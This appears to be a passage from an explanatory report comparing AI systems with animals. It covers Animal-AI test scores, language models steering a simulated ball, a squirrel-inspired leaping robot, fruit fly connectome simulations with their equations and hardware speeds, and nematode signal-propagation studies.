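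### What the agents and the children scored

Crosby and colleagues compared the entrants with a very simple program they wrote by hand. It added up the colours in the left and right halves of the picture and steered towards food and away from danger. The averages below cover only the entrants that passed more tests overall than this program.

| Type of test | Simple program | Average entrant | Best entrant |
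|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an arm of a Y-shaped maze | 72.5% | 76.3% | 88.4% |
| Going round a barrier to reach food | 0% | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| Remembering which arms of a maze it has visited | 7.4% | 30.5% | 51.9% |
| Working out where hidden food must be | 0% | 14.3% | 25.9% |
| Predicting where falling food will land | 40.7% | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| Object permanence | 0% | 8.0% | 25.6% |
| Choosing the larger amount of food | 41.1% | 40.7% | 50.0% |
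| Using objects as tools | 0.8% | 3.4% | 9.5% |

The zeros show that some of the tests work as intended, because a program that only heads for visible food can't go round a barrier or search for something out of sight. The results for choosing the larger amount are less reassuring, because the simple program did as well as the average entrant. A bigger pile of food presumably fills more of the picture, so an agent can often choose it without any notion of number. In the tests with falling food, the average entrant did worse than the simple program. Many agents had seen food only on the ground during training and did not recognise it in the upper half of the picture.

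Beyret and colleagues had stated that people would score close to 100% and that some animal had passed most of the tests. But the animals had passed the original experiments with real food, not the simulated versions. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, pointed out that nobody had checked whether the simulation made the tasks harder. They turned 40 of the tasks into an online game and compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 of the AI agents. The two groups did about equally well at basic navigation, but the children were much better at going round barriers, working out where food must be and understanding object permanence. Both groups did badly at using tools. Since some animals can use tools, the children's low scores probably reflect the simulation, in which they had to push boxes around without hands, as much as their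 own ability.

### Language models in an animal's place

The competition agents were trained from scratch on arenas like these. A language model comes with a great deal of knowledge about walls, ramps and hidden objects, but it has no experience of moving among them. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave three language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) control of the ball in a later version of the environment and tested them on the children's 40 tasks. Each model received a picture and a description of the rules, then wrote out its reasoning and a short list of commands, such as to turn 90 degrees or go forward ten units. After the ball had carried out the commands, the model received another picture.

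The models passed some of the simplest tests, which involve rolling up to food or choosing between rewards, and very few of the harder ones. They never beat the ten best agents from the competition, and the children did better at every level. Showing the models a worked example made no consistent difference.

The comparison was not quite fair to the models. The children could adjust their course at every moment, whereas a model that turned all the way around saw nothing during the turn and could miss food beside it. Models often aimed almost correctly at the food but rolled past it. They were also limited to 30 sets of commands per test and began each test with no memory of the others, while the children could learn from one test to the next. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of steering may have hidden what the models understood.

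*Of Mice and Machines* (2025) removed part of this disadvantage. It compared mice with a reinforcement-learning agent and a language model in an environment containing a threat, and both agents chose an action at every step. Both were often reckless. The language model reacted to a threat it could see but lacked the mice's more varied strategies. Poor steering is a less likely explanation here, but the recklessness may reflect different aims as much as different abilities, because a mouse has a strong interest in staying alive and an agent has only the aim that researchers have given it.

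These results come from 2024 models, which were far weaker than GPT-6 Astra. Given its success on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would probably do much better in Animal-AI. But the ARC games take place on flat grids, where nothing rolls past its target, so they are a poor guide to the size of the improvement. The environment is available for such a comparison. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) presents the current version as a virtual laboratory for studying both animals and AI.

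### Robots that leap

The closest a machine has come to the squirrel experiments is a one-legged robot called Salto. *Monopedal robot branch-to-branch leaping and landing inspired by squirrel balance control* (Yim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it jumped from one narrow pipe to another. The team included Nathaniel Hunt and Robert Full, who had worked on the squirrel study. Science News' *A hopping robot shows off its squirrel-like skills* reports that Yim called it the first time a robot had landed balanced on so small a target. Part of the method came from squirrels, which often undershoot or overshoot slightly but very rarely fall, as *Yim's jumping robot inspired by squirrels' branch-to-branch leaping technique* (Parks, 2025) explains. Salto corrects such errors after touching down by changing its posture and how hard its leg pushes against the pipe.

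Particle News' *Squirrel inspired robot Salto achieves limited success in upright landings* reports that the robot landed in 25 of 30 attempts but balanced upright in only two. If the figures in this news summary are right, Salto is well short of a squirrel even at this one skill. None of Hunt's squirrels fell in any of the three experiments, including those that leapt from an unfamiliar beam. But the squirrels did not always land upright either, so a comparison should count the landings from which the robot and the squirrels could recover.

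Salto's engineers built it for jumping. Other developers are working on general-purpose robot models, single networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One of these, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, appeared in 2025, and its developers have shown it folding paper and packing bags. A robot running such a model has some of the breadth that Salto lacks, and it handles objects in ways that a squirrel can't. But nobody has tested one on a squirrel's tasks, and packing a bag on a table is little evidence that a robot could cope in a tree.

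### A leaping robot and a model that knows about nuts

Suppose engineers improved Salto until it could leap through a wood as well as any squirrel, but it did nothing else. It would arguably pass the only squirrel test that Zador and colleagues mention. Few people would call it as intelligent as a squirrel, because it couldn't look for food, notice a hawk or decide whether a leap was worth making. A test that excluded it would have to cover many abilities without letting a high score in one make up for failure in the others. Crosby and colleagues checked their entrants for this problem by comparing each agent's average score with how much its scores varied across categories. By this measure, they classed only the two best agents as general rather than specialised.

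A language model has nearly the opposite strengths. It can correctly explain why squirrels bury nuts in many places and how they find them again, though it has never buried anything. A paralysed person could explain it too, and nobody would take their inability to dig as a lack of intelligence. So a failure to act counts against the model only if it has had a reasonable chance to act, which is why the difficulties with steering in Animal-AI matter. But a good explanation doesn't show that the model could do what it describes. The three models in that experiment could presumably have explained that an object behind a wall still exists, but they passed very few of the tests that depended on this fact.

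Giving the model a body would raise another problem, because it could then beat squirrels at finding their caches by a method that needs almost no intelligence. A robot with satellite navigation could store the exact position of ten thousand nuts and return to every one, which no squirrel could do. The result would be impressive only if the robot also had to choose safe places to bury the nuts, recognise those places after the leaves had fallen, and find its way with its own senses. A squirrel test would therefore have to state which aids it allows, since the same machine could pass or fail depending on them.

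### Whether animals can be ranked at all

The term "squirrel-level" also assumes that intelligence has levels. If animals formed a single order of intelligence, a machine that matched a squirrel would have passed every animal below it, and the next level would be clear. Beyret and colleagues give this idea some support by saying that nematodes could solve the easiest of their tests, while only animals such as crows and chimpanzees have solved the hardest. But this ranks tasks, and an animal that passes a hard task won't necessarily pass all the easier ones. The AI agents' results didn't follow any such order.

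AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) tried to rank animals by asking people. The researchers chose two primates and two parrots:

| | Primate | Parrot |
|---|---|---|
| Larger brain | Squirrel monkey, 3.2 billion neurons | Blue-and-yellow macaw, 3.1 billion |
| Smaller brain | Owl monkey, 1.5 billion | Grey parrot, 1.6 billion |

Researchers collected reports of how birds and primates behave in the wild and, where they could, removed details that would show which of the two an animal was. They then asked 83 people to judge how intelligent the behaviour seemed. The participants also rated how relevant each kind of behaviour was to intelligence, and the researchers used these ratings to weight the scores.

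Overall, the participants judged the two animals with more neurons to be more intelligent. They favoured neither primates nor birds, although the two groups' brains are structured very differently. McCaslin (2019), who wrote about the survey for AI Impacts, notes that birds have a substantially larger share of their neurons in the cortex than mammals do. The result fits the idea that the number of neurons matters more than how they are arranged.

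The ratings are weak evidence for a single scale of intelligence, however. The two larger-brained animals were rated higher because both use tools, which participants took as a strong sign of intelligence, and neither of the other two has been seen using them in the wild. The results for other behaviour were mixed. With only four species, one kind of behaviour could easily have produced the pattern by chance. The researchers also had no independent measure of the animals' intelligence to check the ratings against. They defended the method by noting that people can judge one another's intelligence to some extent. In one study, husbands' and wives' ratings of each other had a correlation of 0.6 with test scores. But people have far more experience judging each other than judging animals such as parrots.

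There is better evidence for a common scale within primates. AI Impacts cites 2011 research by Simon Reader and colleagues, which found that primates with more reports of one kind of clever behaviour, such as using tools, tended to have more reports of others, such as learning from one another. These counts also had a correlation of 0.7 with laboratory test results. Outside primates there is less evidence, and some of it is contradictory.

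The survey didn't include squirrels, which have less than a third as many neurons as the owl monkey. Tree squirrels aren't known for using tools, so participants would probably have rated them low, even though the best robots still can't match a squirrel's leaps. Participants might rate a language model highly if it can design a tool. Even if such ratings ranked animals correctly, they wouldn't show how large the gap is between a squirrel and a human.

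## How a fly's wiring diagram becomes a running simulation

The fruit fly's connectome records how its neurons connect to one another, which a neuron count leaves out. In 2024, researchers turned the connectome into a simulation of the whole brain. Getting from a dissected brain to the simulation takes several steps, and most of them lose some information or require a guess.

### From brain tissue to a list of connections

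To make this connectome, called FlyWire, researchers cut a fly's brain into extremely thin slices and photographed each slice with an electron microscope, which can show individual synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues then aligned the photographs and used software to trace each neuron from one slice to the next.

The software makes mistakes, such as losing a thin branch or joining two cells, so people have to check its work, which researchers call proofreading. For FlyWire, this took about 33 person-years, shared among fly laboratories, teams at Princeton and Cambridge, and volunteers. When proofreaders went over 826 neurons again, they changed very little, and the old and new versions scored 99.2% on a measure of agreement by volume.

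The synapses are less complete than the neurons. Other software detected about 130 million of them, recording each as a pair of points, one where a neuron releases its chemical signal and one where another neuron receives it. A synapse can enter the connectome only if both points lie on traced neurons. About 94% of the sending points do, but only 45% of the receiving points, because most receiving points are on tiny twigs that nobody has reattached to their neurons. The finished map therefore has 54.5 million synapses between neurons, well under half the number detected. A simulation could compensate for evenly spread losses by strengthening every remaining synapse, but the proportion missing varies from one brain region to another, so some neurons probably receive too little input.

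The software also reports some synapses that don't exist, so Dorkenwald and colleagues usually treat two neurons as connected only if they share at least five synapses, which leaves 2.7 million connections. Simulations can include the weaker connections too. The one in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) has roughly 15 million connections.

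The last step is to give each connection a sign. Whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving neuron depends largely on which chemical, or neurotransmitter, it releases. Software estimates the transmitter from how the synapse looks. Dorkenwald and colleagues combine the estimates across each neuron's synapses, assuming that each neuron releases only one transmitter. They count neurons that release acetylcholine as excitatory and those that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory. However, some fly neurons release more than one transmitter, and glutamate can also excite.

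A map of one fly would be of limited use if every fly had different wiring. Researchers compared FlyWire with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain and found that the strong connections and the number of neurons of each type largely matched. The main exception was the mushroom body, a structure flies need for learning about smells, where the principal neurons differed a lot between the two flies.

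### Maps that include the nerve cord

FlyWire stops at the neck, so it leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. According to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, the cord has about 20,000 neurons. Around 1,300 descending neurons carry commands to it from the brain, and around 1,800 ascending neurons carry signals back. Biologists already had maps of the cord, but from other flies, and had matched only a minority of the linking neurons between maps.

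Two newer connectomes each cover the brain and nerve cord of a single fly. BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord) comes from a female, and the other, published in *Cell* in 2026, comes from a male. The figures below for BANC come from *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026), and those for the male come from *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026). Both papers describe a simulation built from a connectome.

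| Connectome | Covers | Neurons | Connected pairs, including weak links | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire | Female brain | 139,255 | about 15 million | 54.5 million |
| BANC | Female brain and nerve cord | 172,433 | 11.75 million | 35.7 million |
| Male central nervous system | Male brain and nerve cord | about 166,700 | 25.6 million | – |

BANC has more neurons than FlyWire but a third fewer synapses. Two female flies are very unlikely to differ that much, so the gap presumably reflects how many synapses each team could detect and attach to neurons.

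### Two equations for every neuron

A connectome lists neurons and their connections. To simulate it, researchers have to add a rule for how each neuron responds to its inputs. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model neuron that keeps a gradually decaying sum of its inputs and fires when the sum crosses a threshold. They applied this model to all 127,400 proofread neurons in an earlier release of FlyWire. According to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, most of the neurons missing from that release were light-sensing cells. A previous attempt, *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, modeled only 20,089 neurons and had to predict their connections from images of individual cells.

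In Shiu's model each neuron has a voltage *v* and an input *g*, both in millivolts. They change over time, measured in milliseconds, as follows:

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

The left-hand sides are the rates at which *v* and *g* change. A neuron with no input rests at −52 millivolts. An input draws the voltage towards a level *g* above that, but the voltage takes about 20 milliseconds to respond, while the input fades in about 5. If the voltage passes −45, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and ignores its inputs for 2.2 milliseconds. Its spike reaches the neurons it connects to after 1.8 milliseconds and changes the input of each one by:

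0.275 × (number of synapses) × (+1 if excitatory, −1 if inhibitory)

Every neuron follows the same equations with the same numbers, so neurons differ only in their connections. Shiu and colleagues took the numbers from earlier research on flies, except for the 0.275 millivolts per synapse, the model's one free parameter. They trained the model only by setting this value so that a motor neuron used in feeding fired at about 80% of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second.

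To see how much input a neuron needs, suppose one is at rest when several spikes arrive at the same instant and raise its input from zero to *G*. The solution of the two equations is then:

v + 52 = (G / 3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

The voltage rises for about 9 milliseconds, peaks at 0.157 × *G* above rest, and then falls. It gets no higher because most of the input has faded before the voltage can catch up. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so *G* must be at least 7 / 0.157, or about 44.5 millivolts. Each synapse contributes 0.275 millivolts to *G*, so reaching the threshold takes about 160 synapses.

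A typical connection in the fly's brain has fewer than ten synapses, and fewer than 1% of FlyWire's 2.7 million connections have 100 or more. A single spike from one neuron can therefore rarely make another fire, which usually takes spikes from many neurons at nearly the same time. Repeated spikes add up, though. At 100 spikes a second, each synapse adds an average of 0.275 × 5 × 0.1, or 0.14 millivolts, to the input, so about 50 synapses would be enough to bring the receiving neuron to its threshold.

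### What the model predicted about feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire and recorded the response of MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. MN9 fired in every simulation that used the measured connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 after they shuffled those strengths at random, so the response depends on the measured strengths.

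They then compared the model with live flies. They bred flies in which a red light switches on neurons of one chosen type, and checked whether the flies extended that segment of the proboscis. They did this for 106 types of neuron in the feeding region and activated the same types in the model:

| | Flies extended it | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

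The model found 10 of the 14 types that cause extension, with only one false alarm. This is more impressive than its overall accuracy of 95%, because most types had no effect and predicting "no extension" every time would have been 87% accurate.

The model also made some new predictions. One group of taste neurons, known as Ir94e, responds to low concentrations of salt, and researchers had suggested that it attracts flies to salt. In the model, these neurons made MN9 fire less, but could not stop its response to strong sugar. When Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons in live flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis to a weak sugar solution, but still extended it to a strong one. Bitter-sensing neurons suppressed the response to both solutions. Both results matched the model's predictions.

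The model predicted that water and sugar activate many of the same neurons, and identified some that a fly should need to respond to water. The researchers silenced six of these in live flies, and in five cases the flies responded to water less often. They also silenced five neurons that respond to water in the model but aren't needed for its response. Silencing four of these made no significant difference, as predicted.

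Grooming is a more independent test, because Shiu and colleagues had used feeding to set the free parameter. Flies clean their antennae when sensory neurons there detect movement. When the researchers activated 147 of these neurons in the model, it picked out the main types of neuron that earlier experiments had linked to grooming. The model also made a prediction that would be hard to guess from the wiring. Two groups of sensory neurons connect directly to the same relay neuron, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78, but only the first group made the relay neuron fire strongly. Recordings from live flies matched this prediction. In the model, three inhibitory neurons block the second group's signal, but Shiu and colleagues had not tested this explanation in flies.

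The researchers could check 164 predictions in total, and 91% held. Without the 106 from the red-light experiment, the figure is 84%, which is fairer because it excludes that experiment's many easy negatives. Making every synapse 30% weaker or stronger, with the stimulus adjusted to compensate, reduced overall accuracy only to 85% or 88%. Whether synapses are excitatory or inhibitory matters more. When the researchers treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding, and the false-alarm rate in the red-light comparison rose from 1% to 16%.

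Minnick and colleagues also tested the model by running the same equations, with the same parameters, on the BANC connectome. Sugar still activated MN9 and bitter still suppressed it. But MN9 fired only about twice a second when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 200 times a second, and not at all when they fired 100 times a second. Water had no effect on it. BANC has about half as many synapses per neuron as FlyWire, which may explain the weak or missing responses. If so, the 0.275 millivolts is partly a correction for synapses missing from one map, and researchers would have to reset it for each new map.

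### Fitting the unknown parameters to a task

Neurons certainly differ in their properties, though it is convenient to treat them as identical. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) kept the measured wiring and used training to find the properties that the map doesn't contain. Its model covers the part of the visual system that detects motion and has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, joined by 1.5 million connections. Many of these neurons don't spike, so the model gives them voltages that vary smoothly.

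The wiring in this part of the brain repeats across the fly's field of view, so the researchers could assume that all neurons of one type have the same properties. That left 734 unknown numbers, which describe how quickly each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage, and the strength of the synapses between types. Without the connectome, there would have been well over a million.

The researchers found these numbers much as AI developers train a network. They fed video clips to the model's light-sensing cells, and a small extra network used the resulting activity to estimate how each part of the picture was moving. The program then adjusted the 734 numbers to reduce the error in those estimates, without changing the wiring. Training used no recordings of real neurons, so the researchers could save those for testing.

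They trained 50 versions from different starting values and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Biologists know whether 32 types of visual neuron respond mainly when the light gets brighter or when it gets dimmer. Taken together, the ten versions predicted this correctly for all 32. They also correctly predicted that the neurons called T4 and T5 detect the direction of motion, while the neurons that feed into them do not.

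These results needed both the wiring and the training. With the full wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the model could still predict which neurons prefer brightening, but it was poor at predicting which ones detect direction. A model trained with only the connections between types of neuron, not between individual neurons, predicted activity poorly. The researchers think the method works partly because each neuron connects to few others, which leaves fewer connection strengths to find. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, by copying only which units connected and training the copy on the same task. The activity of the original and the copy had a correlation of 0.85 when the network had 10% of the possible connections, but only 0.38 at 80%.

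Even so, models with the same wiring, trained on the same task, did not always produce the same result. One kind of T4 neuron responds to upward motion in a real fly. In some of the 50 trained models it did too, but in others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The models that matched the real fly had the lowest average error, at 5.297 compared with 5.316 and 5.357 for the other two groups. That margin is so small that someone without recordings from real flies would have had little reason to trust it.

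This approach also requires researchers to know what a circuit is for. They can safely assume that neurons behind the eye detect motion, but defining a training task would be much harder for a whole brain, which also controls feeding, grooming, courtship and flight. Shiu's model needs no training task, so it can cover the entire brain, although it describes each neuron more crudely.

### How fast it runs, and on what

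The simulation updates every neuron once per simulated tenth of a millisecond, or about 1.4 billion updates per simulated second. A modern AI chip could easily do that much arithmetic. The difficulty is memory, because whenever a neuron fires, the computer has to look up all the neurons it connects to, which may be anywhere in the brain. AI chips are best at large, regular blocks of multiplication, but a fly's wiring is irregular. Most neurons have a modest number of connections, while one receives input from more than 10,000 others.

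Shiu and colleagues needed about five minutes on one processor thread to simulate one second. Wang and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States used the same software, Brian 2, and ran the model much faster, though still 4.4 to 14 times slower than real time. They then moved it to 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. These are neuromorphic chips, in which many small cores each store their own neurons and exchange messages only when a neuron fires.

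| Hardware | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|
| Conventional processor, Brian 2 (Wang and colleagues) | 4.4 to 14 seconds |
| 12 Loihi 2 chips (Wang and colleagues) | 0.054 to 5.8 seconds |
| One FPGA, brain and nerve cord (Ye) | 0.87 seconds on average |

The range for Loihi 2 is wide because its speed depends on how many neurons are firing. In the sugar experiment, only about 0.3% were active, and the chips ran nearly 20 times faster than real time. When Wang and colleagues made every neuron fire five times a second, the chips could barely keep up with real time, and at ten times a second they fell behind.

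Ye ran the male connectome, including the nerve cord, on a single FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. Simulating 100 milliseconds of activity took 86.8 milliseconds on average, and never more than 93.1 in 2,000 tests in which the visual neurons received images of handwritten digits. Brighter images made more neurons fire, which sometimes pushed the time past 100 milliseconds. To fit the neurons into the chip's memory, Ye compressed each neuron's record from 41 bits to 24. Only 42% of the spikes then exactly matched those of the uncompressed version, though the overall level of activity hardly changed. This is a small loss for now, because Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's exact firing rates to be accurate.

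Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ye reports how much power their chips used, so we can't make a good comparison with a real fly's energy use. The fly would certainly use less, since even a chip drawing one watt would use roughly 800,000 times as much power as a fly's brain.

Computing power therefore no longer limits this model at the scale of a fly. One inexpensive chip can usually run it in real time, and a faster chip would only produce the same predictions sooner. Hardware still limits simulations of mammal brains. Wang and colleagues estimate that storing just the synapse strengths of a human brain would take about a million gigabytes of memory.

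### What the model leaves out

Missing information limits the fly model. To find the gaps, Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour, having written down the criteria for success beforehand. Seven pathways passed. In these, the signal got through, the response met its criterion, and the response disappeared in a rewired control. The control was a copy of the connectome in which each neuron kept the number and sign of its connections but had different partners. Several of the other pathways failed because the model lacks features of a real brain.

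Some neurons pass current directly to one another through electrical synapses, which FlyWire's images are not sharp enough to show. When an object looms, a large neuron called the giant fibre activates a motor neuron that makes the fly jump away. BANC shows only 13 chemical synapses between these two neurons, and in the simulation the signal did not reach the motor neuron until Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand to represent the electrical synapse.

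All the model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. An inhibitory neuron can't quieten one that is already silent, so the model misses any behaviour that starts when inhibition stops. Shiu and colleagues suspect this is why the model failed to predict that an inhibitory neuron type called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis.

The model leaves out slower chemical signals, such as neuropeptides, which change how other neurons behave without passing through an ordinary synapse. A type of neuron called Usnea is essential for feeding in real flies but made no difference in the model. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. The model also doesn't represent hunger or thirst.

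The model treats every neuron as a single point that spikes, and ignores differences in shape and receptor type. But some fly neurons never spike, and parts of one large visual neuron work almost independently of each other.

A realistic simulation needs synapses with the correct signs and strengths. In BANC, the software predicted the wrong transmitter for a pair of neurons that restrain the response to smells, so in the simulation they excite the cells they should inhibit. This error was only a small part of a larger problem with smell. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the neurons that represent odours in the mushroom body. In the simulation, it activated 68%. Different odours activated mostly the same cells, which kept firing after the odour had gone. Minnick and colleagues brought the percentage down to a realistic level by reducing one class of synapses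 to 15% of its strength, but they could not have worked out that change from the connectome.

The connections in Shiu's model never change, so a simulated fly responds to an odour the same way the thousandth time as it did the first. Minnick and colleagues had to add a rule for changing synapses before their fly could learn, and they tested it in a simulated body.

A sharper microscope might reveal the electrical contacts between neurons, but it wouldn't show how often a neuron fires at rest or how it responds to neuropeptides. To learn that, researchers have to record from living animals. Such recordings in the nematode show that signals often don't spread as the wiring would suggest.

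## What the nematode shows about wiring and behaviour

Biologists published a wiring diagram of the nematode *C. elegans* in 1986, almost forty years before the fly's. The worm has only 302 neurons, and ordinary computers have long been able to simulate that many simple model neurons. Yet nobody has built a simulation that does everything the worm does, which includes crawling, feeding, laying eggs, sleeping, and learning to approach odours it has met with food. If a wiring diagram were enough to reproduce an animal's behaviour, we would expect someone to have done it with the worm first.

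The original map had gaps, but they no longer explain much. Zanichelli and colleagues recount that the map took 15 years because the available computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, so the researchers traced neurons across printed photographs with coloured pens. The researchers combined images of five worms, including a larva and a male. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) describes a major gap in the nerve cord, which other researchers had filled by assuming that a few traced neurons were typical of the rest. Biologists have since made about ten more maps, each from a single worm, and the wiring is largely the same across worms.

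### Two attempts at a whole worm

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the worm at every level, from the ion channels in its cells (pores that let electric charge through) to the movement of its body. Its contributors simulated a realistic body with muscles and connected it to a model nervous system based on the connectome. Biologists had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the contributors had to estimate the others from similar channels in other species.

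The simulated worm can make basic movements, but it cannot follow a smell, find a comfortable temperature or learn. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back, so the worm cannot sense the results of its own movements. In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023), Haspel, Baker and colleagues praise OpenWorm for starting the work and conclude that data was the limiting factor throughout.

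BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024, simulates the full loop between brain, body and environment, according to Wang-Chen and Ramdya in *The embodied brain* (2026). The simulated worm combines information from its senses and moves along a realistic zigzag path. Zhao's team took the wiring and neuron shapes from measurements of real worms. They had no measurements of the connection strengths, so they adjusted them until the simulated neurons tended to be active together in roughly the way that recorded neurons are. Such models also commonly lack data on the link from nerve to muscle. Wang-Chen and Ramdya note that researchers often leave the strength of a body's actuators as a free parameter because it is so hard to measure.

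A realistic path is weak evidence that the fitted strengths are correct. Haspel and colleagues point out that many different sets of neuron properties can produce the same behaviour, so it is essentially impossible to infer from a worm's movement how its neurons affect one another. Finding that out requires activating a neuron and recording how the others respond.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

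Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how activating one neuron affects others across most of the worm's head. They bred worms with neurons modified to become active when light hits them and to glow more brightly when their calcium level rises, which is a sign of activity. Every 30 seconds, the researchers aimed a laser at a single neuron for up to half a second and filmed the responses of the rest. They recorded 113 worms, awake but held still, for up to 40 minutes each.

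The researchers recorded from 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and tested 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of all possible pairs. In 1,310 of the tested pairs, or 6%, stimulating the first neuron changed the activity of the second reliably enough for the researchers to call the two functionally connected. This is a lower bound, because their test was strict and many pairs had too few trials to decide either way. About 11% of these connections were inhibitory. A functional connection may be indirect, with the signal passing through other neurons.

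Randi and colleagues simulated the same experiment to see what responses they could predict from the wiring. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome and its sign from gene activity, and made standard assumptions about timing. The simulation was partly right. Pairs that it predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more than others, and directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other than neurons several steps apart.

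Overall, though, the predictions were poor. The wiring-based simulation had an R² below 0, which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. Some neurons responded strongly when the simulation predicted almost no response, and a large fraction of the directly wired pairs showed no functional connection.

The simulation's assumptions may partly explain the mismatch. But the researchers found the silent wired pairs without a simulation, by comparing the recordings with the map. A better objection is that the worms were immobilised and the added genes made them sluggish. When free, they crawled at about 0.02 millimetres a second instead of the usual 0.15. Signals might spread differently in a healthy worm that is looking for food. Even so, when Randi and colleagues used the measurements to predict which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms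 without the light-activated system, the predictions were better than those of the wiring-based simulation.

### Why signals depart from the wiring

One reason is that the strengths and signs of the connections in a connectome are estimates that may be wrong. For example, the temperature-sensing neuron AFD can inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY overall because it also releases a neuropeptide.

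Randi and colleagues tested how much of the disagreement came from such errors. They fitted the strengths and signs of the connections to their measurements, without adding any connections missing from the map. The fit improved but was still poor, so some signals probably travelled by routes that are not in the connectome.

Neuropeptides are one such route, because neurons can release them outside synapses, and the molecules drift to any cell with the right receptor. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet many neurons responded when the researchers stimulated it. Three of the neuron types that responded have no direct connection from RID. The shortest paths to them through the wiring rely on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms. All three have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes.

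The researchers then repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release neuropeptides in this way. In these worms, the three types of neuron responded to RID weakly or not at all. Across the mutants, a smaller proportion of pairs were functionally connected, and the signals agreed better with the wiring, though still not well. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs that were connected in ordinary worms and clearly unconnected in the mutants. These pairs make up only 4% of the functional connections, but the count leaves out pairs that communicate through both synapses and neuropeptides. Many of these signals arrived as quickly as the others, although biologists had thought of neuropeptides mainly as slow influences on a neuron's general readiness to fire.

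The worm's connectome, unlike the fly's, includes electrical synapses, but images of these contacts don't show how easily current passes through them. Current can often flow in either direction, so the map also may not show which neuron drives the other. Electrical synapses clearly matter in the worm. Many of its neurons come in left and right pairs, often joined by an electrical synapse, and these pairs were eight times more likely than random pairs to be functionally connected.

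Some connections may also work only at certain times. Chemicals in the brain can switch whole sets of connections on or off, and experience changes synapses. In Randi's experiment, one neuron's response to another varied from trial to trial and sometimes changed from excitation to inhibition. Two connected neurons that didn't signal to each other in an immobilised worm might therefore do so in a hungry one. Wiring also differs slightly between worms, but this seems a smaller problem.

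### The same wiring can produce different activity

Even with every route on the map, biologists would still need to know how each neuron responds to its inputs. Haspel and colleagues quote a 2013 paper by the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, who wrote that nobody could go "from the wiring diagram to the dynamics of even two neurons" without this information.

Two neurons are enough to show why. Suppose A excites B and B excites A, through equally strong connections. When one is active, the other becomes active a moment later, at a level given by:

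next activity = gain × present activity, up to a maximum of 2

The gain is how strongly a neuron responds to a given input, and here both neurons have the same gain. If a brief touch sets A's activity to 1, the signal then goes round the loop as follows:

| Step | Active neuron | Gain of 0.8 | Gain of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | B | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 2 | A | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 3 | B | 0.51 | 1.73 |
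| 4 | A | 0.41 | 2 |
| 10 | A | 0.11 | 2 |

With a gain of 0.8, the signal fades and no trace of the touch remains, while with a gain of 1.2, the activity rises to its maximum and stays there, so the loop acts as a simple memory. The two versions have identical connectomes. A small error in estimating the gain, 0.8 instead of 1.2, would produce a model of the circuit with no memory.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem in larger networks. One simulated network, the teacher, stood for a real brain. They trained a second network, the student, which had the same connections but started with different neuron properties, such as gains. Students that learned the teacher's task often did it with different internal activity, so the connectome and the task together were not enough to determine what the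 neurons were doing. Lappalainen and colleagues had the same difficulty with their models of the fly's visual system, some of which preferred the wrong direction of motion after training.

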